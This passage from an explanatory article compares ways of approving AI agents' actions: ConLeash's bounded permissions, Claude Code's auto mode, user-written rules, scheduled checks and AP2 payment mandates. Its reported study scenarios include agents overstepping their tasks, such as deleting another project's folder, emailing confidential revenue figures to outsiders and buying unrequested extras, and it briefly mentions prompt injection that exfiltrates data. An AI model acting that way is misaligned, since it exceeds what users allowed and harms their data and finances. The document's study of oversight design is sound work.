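|---|---|---|
| "Always allow" for a tool | 0 of 291 | 0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 6 of 291 | 2.1% |
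| ConLeash | 278 of 291 | 95.5% |

The first result was inevitable, because a standing permission for a whole tool ignores the arguments.

Li and colleagues caution that auto mode and ConLeash have different purposes, and describe them as complementary. Auto mode's classifier checks for actions that are risky in themselves, whereas ConLeash checks whether an action goes beyond what the user has already allowed. In one session, an agent that had been working in `projectA` deleted a folder in `projectB`. Auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary local file operation, but ConLeash flagged it.

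The test also favours ConLeash because Li and colleagues labelled the crossings using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. Some of the 291 calls may have been what the developer wanted. A developer who had asked the agent to tidy up both projects would not have objected to that deletion. The percentages measure how well each method detects a change of scope, not the share of harm it prevents.

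About one in five calls crossed a boundary, or about six per session. Asking about every call would have meant about 29 prompts per session. Asking only at crossings would have cut that by roughly 80%, not counting any prompts needed to set the first boundaries. Li and colleagues don't report how many unnecessary prompts ConLeash would have added in these sessions.

Someone still has to read and judge each remaining prompt. With the invented rates used earlier for reading (0.5) and recognition (0.6), people would catch about 29% of the unwanted crossings (0.955 × 0.5 × 0.6). They would catch none of the wrong values inside a boundary, because no prompt would appear.

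That exchange is worthwhile only if enough of the wrong values fall outside the boundaries. Suppose that people who are asked to approve every value read only a fifth of the prompts, and so catch 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of all wrong values. Bounded permission would catch more if over about 42% of wrong values fell outside the boundaries. A prompt injection that sends data to a stranger will usually cross a boundary, but an agent that picks the wrong file from an approved folder won't.

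### What 16 people chose

Li and colleagues also compared ConLeash with an ordinary prompt offering "Allow", "Deny" and "Always allow" in a study of 16 people. Each person did three tasks with each interface. Four of the six tasks included calls that went beyond the request. In one, the agent sent a project update to the right company, then emailed confidential revenue figures to two outsiders.

Participants chose a bounded "Always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% for the unlimited version in the ordinary prompt. People seem more willing to grant a lasting permission when they can limit it. Respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues were also more comfortable giving agents bounded, low-risk access. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls run under permissions that participants had already given. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and one had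 no preference.

Before the study, only 3 of the 16 participants said they usually read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they at least sometimes chose "Always allow" just to stop the prompts. Their 13.3% rate with the ordinary interface seems low by comparison, perhaps because a researcher was watching over a video call.

Li and colleagues argue that bounded grants made people safer because every call outside the approved range triggered a new prompt. But they report which permissions people granted, not how often people refused the unwanted calls. People who don't read prompts may also click through the new one, or respond to it by approving a wider range.

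The written prohibitions avoid that problem because ConLeash blocks the action without asking. Participants wrote 48 of them, and the software correctly enforced 45. The three failures came from instructions that were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos".

### When people write their own rules

Yan's experiment gives a reason to doubt that people will decide much in advance. In the simulated day described earlier, one group of 35 people first chose a rule ("Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information.

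The group that wrote rules stopped the least overreach, meaning actions that went beyond the assigned task:

| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Average prompts | Average time, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model first, then the participant | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The participant's rules first, then the participant | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

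After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the group that wrote rules and the group that decided every action remained reliable. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger among the original recruits.

The rules blocked little because most of them only triggered a prompt. Participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10. The agent attempted 245 actions that went beyond the task. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "Do it automatically" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. So participants explicitly approved about 90% of the actions that went beyond the task and ran.

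"Ask me first" only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious compromise between the other two choices. Private information is the clearest example. Both attempts to read it went beyond the task, so "Never" would have blocked them without interfering with the task itself. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "Never", while 23 chose to be asked. Choosing to be asked was understandable, because participants didn't know what the agent would try to do later.

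It is less clear why people who had written rules then approved more of the actions they saw. Selection could explain part of the difference, because "Never" rules removed some of the actions those people disliked most. But it can't explain all of it, because 60% of all 245 attempts, including those the rules settled, went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. Perhaps having written rules made people feel protected. All three groups reported similar, high levels of control, but Yan didn't test why people approved each action.

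Participants also didn't always stick to what they had said beforehand. Before the simulated day, they judged examples such as an assistant deciding to read their private messages. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to an example was later asked to approve a similar action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Some may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details. Still, people who want a firm limit probably shouldn't rely on themselves to enforce it at each prompt.

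### Would exact limits have helped?

Yan's rules covered whole categories with no limits on recipients, amounts or folders, so the experiment didn't test bounded permissions like those in ConLeash. Three of the four categories mixed actions the task needed with actions it didn't. For example, someone who allowed all spending would have paid for extras, while someone who forbade it would have missed the ride to the airport.

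The list of actions in Yan's study suggests which limits would have separated the required actions from the unwanted ones. For messages, a list of allowed recipients would have worked well. The task required writing to a dinner host, a roommate and a colleague, and the unwanted actions were a call to the airport and a public post.

A spending cap alone would have made things worse. The necessary airport ride cost $35, while the unrequested travel insurance and lounge pass cost $12 and $25. A $30 limit would have blocked the ride and allowed both extras. "Spend up to $40 on a ride to the airport" would have allowed the ride and blocked the extras, because it limits the purpose as well as the amount.

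Writing such rules takes work, and people may not think of the right limit until they see a particular request. Yan suggests that software could propose rules from experience. If someone keeps approving messages to one recipient, the software could offer to allow messages to that recipient while still asking about new ones. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the person may just be tired of being asked. A proposed rule therefore needs the user's separate approval, with the recipient shown in full.

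### When to ask

With a bounded permission, an agent asks for approval when a value falls outside the limits. Another approach is to decide when to ask based on how much time a check would save. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people use real agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the result.

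When people noticed that a result was wrong, they generally went back through the agent's steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules checks to minimize the expected total time. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* steps in a row are all correct is *p*ⁿ. In their shopping task, each step had an 87.5% chance of success, so the chance that every step was correct was about 59% after four steps (0.875⁴) and about 34% after all eight (0.875⁸).

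Suppose the agent makes a mistake at step 2 of the shopping task, where each step takes 20 seconds to redo. If the user checks only after step 8, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If she also checks after step 4, it has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 7, the agent has to redo two steps either way, so the earlier check takes time without saving any.

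Forty-eight people then tried both approaches with a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 265 seconds with one check at the end and 229 seconds with checks along the way, a saving of 13.5%. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer. Checks along the way were preferred by 81% of participants.

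The main comparison used only runs in which the agent made an error. Extra checks can't save time when there is nothing to redo, so the average saving in practice would be smaller and would shrink further as agents became more reliable. The model also assumes that a check always reveals whether the work is correct, but in the initial study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

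These checks come after the agent has acted, which is a bigger limitation for approval prompts. The agent can redo a draft or a shopping basket, but it can't take back an email to a stranger. Zhou and colleagues optimised for time rather than safety, and suggest that future systems should require checks for high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent seems.

The two kinds of check can work together. The bookkeeper's agent could stop after gathering the invoices so that she could confirm it had the right quarter before it spent time on the summary. Because she couldn't undo sending the email, the agent would then show her the exact recipient and attachment just before sending it, unless she had already approved a range that included them.

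### An exact purchase or a range set in advance

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supports both exact and bounded approval for purchases. It uses digitally signed authorisations called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant, while a separate Payment Mandate authorises the payment.

Each mandate can be open or closed. An open Checkout Mandate records the user's goals and limits before the agent has settled on a basket, while a closed one authorises a specific, final checkout. These terms belong to version 0.2, which replaced the first version's "Intent" and "Cart" mandates, according to documentation for FARIGATE, a program that verifies agents' payments.

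Suppose the bookkeeper wants her agent to buy two toner cartridges. With exact approval, the agent fills a basket and the shop sends a signed checkout for two cartridges at €84 in total. She sees these details and approves them. Under AP2's specification, a hash binds the closed mandate to that checkout, so her approval doesn't cover a changed price.

With approval in advance, she might authorize the agent on Monday to buy two cartridges of a named model by Friday, from either of two shops, for at most €90 in total. On Wednesday, the agent finds them for €84. According to a guide by Eco, a vendor, the agent then signs the closed mandate with its own key, without asking her again. The parties verifying the purchase receive her open mandate and the agent's closed one, and check the purchase against every limit.

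The two forms respond differently when something changes:

| What happens | She approved the exact €84 checkout | She approved the range |
|---|---|---|
| The price rises to €88 | She has to approve again | The purchase goes through |
| The price rises to €94 | She has to approve again | The purchase fails the check |
| The agent switches to the other shop | She has to approve again | The purchase goes through |
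| The agent chooses the wrong model | She can catch it if she reads the checkout | The purchase fails the check, because her limits name the model |

In the last row, the range offers better protection than a prompt she might not read. But if she had written only "toner, up to €90", the wrong model would have passed, and she wouldn't have seen it until the parcel arrived. The range also gives the agent no reason to find the lowest price, since €84 and €90 are both within the limit.

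Setting the limit in advance has the same advantage as typing an amount from an invoice, because the €90 comes from the bookkeeper, not the agent. That advantage disappears if the agent drafts the limits and she only signs them. She could then overlook a limit of €900 that should be €90, as she could any other wrong value on a screen, and approving it might expose her to a larger loss than a single bad purchase would.

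An approved range should also expire. Eco reports that AP2's specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task. ConLeash's rules don't yet support time limits such as "allow for today", so a folder permission someone grants for the third-quarter audit could still apply when the fourth-quarter files arrive.
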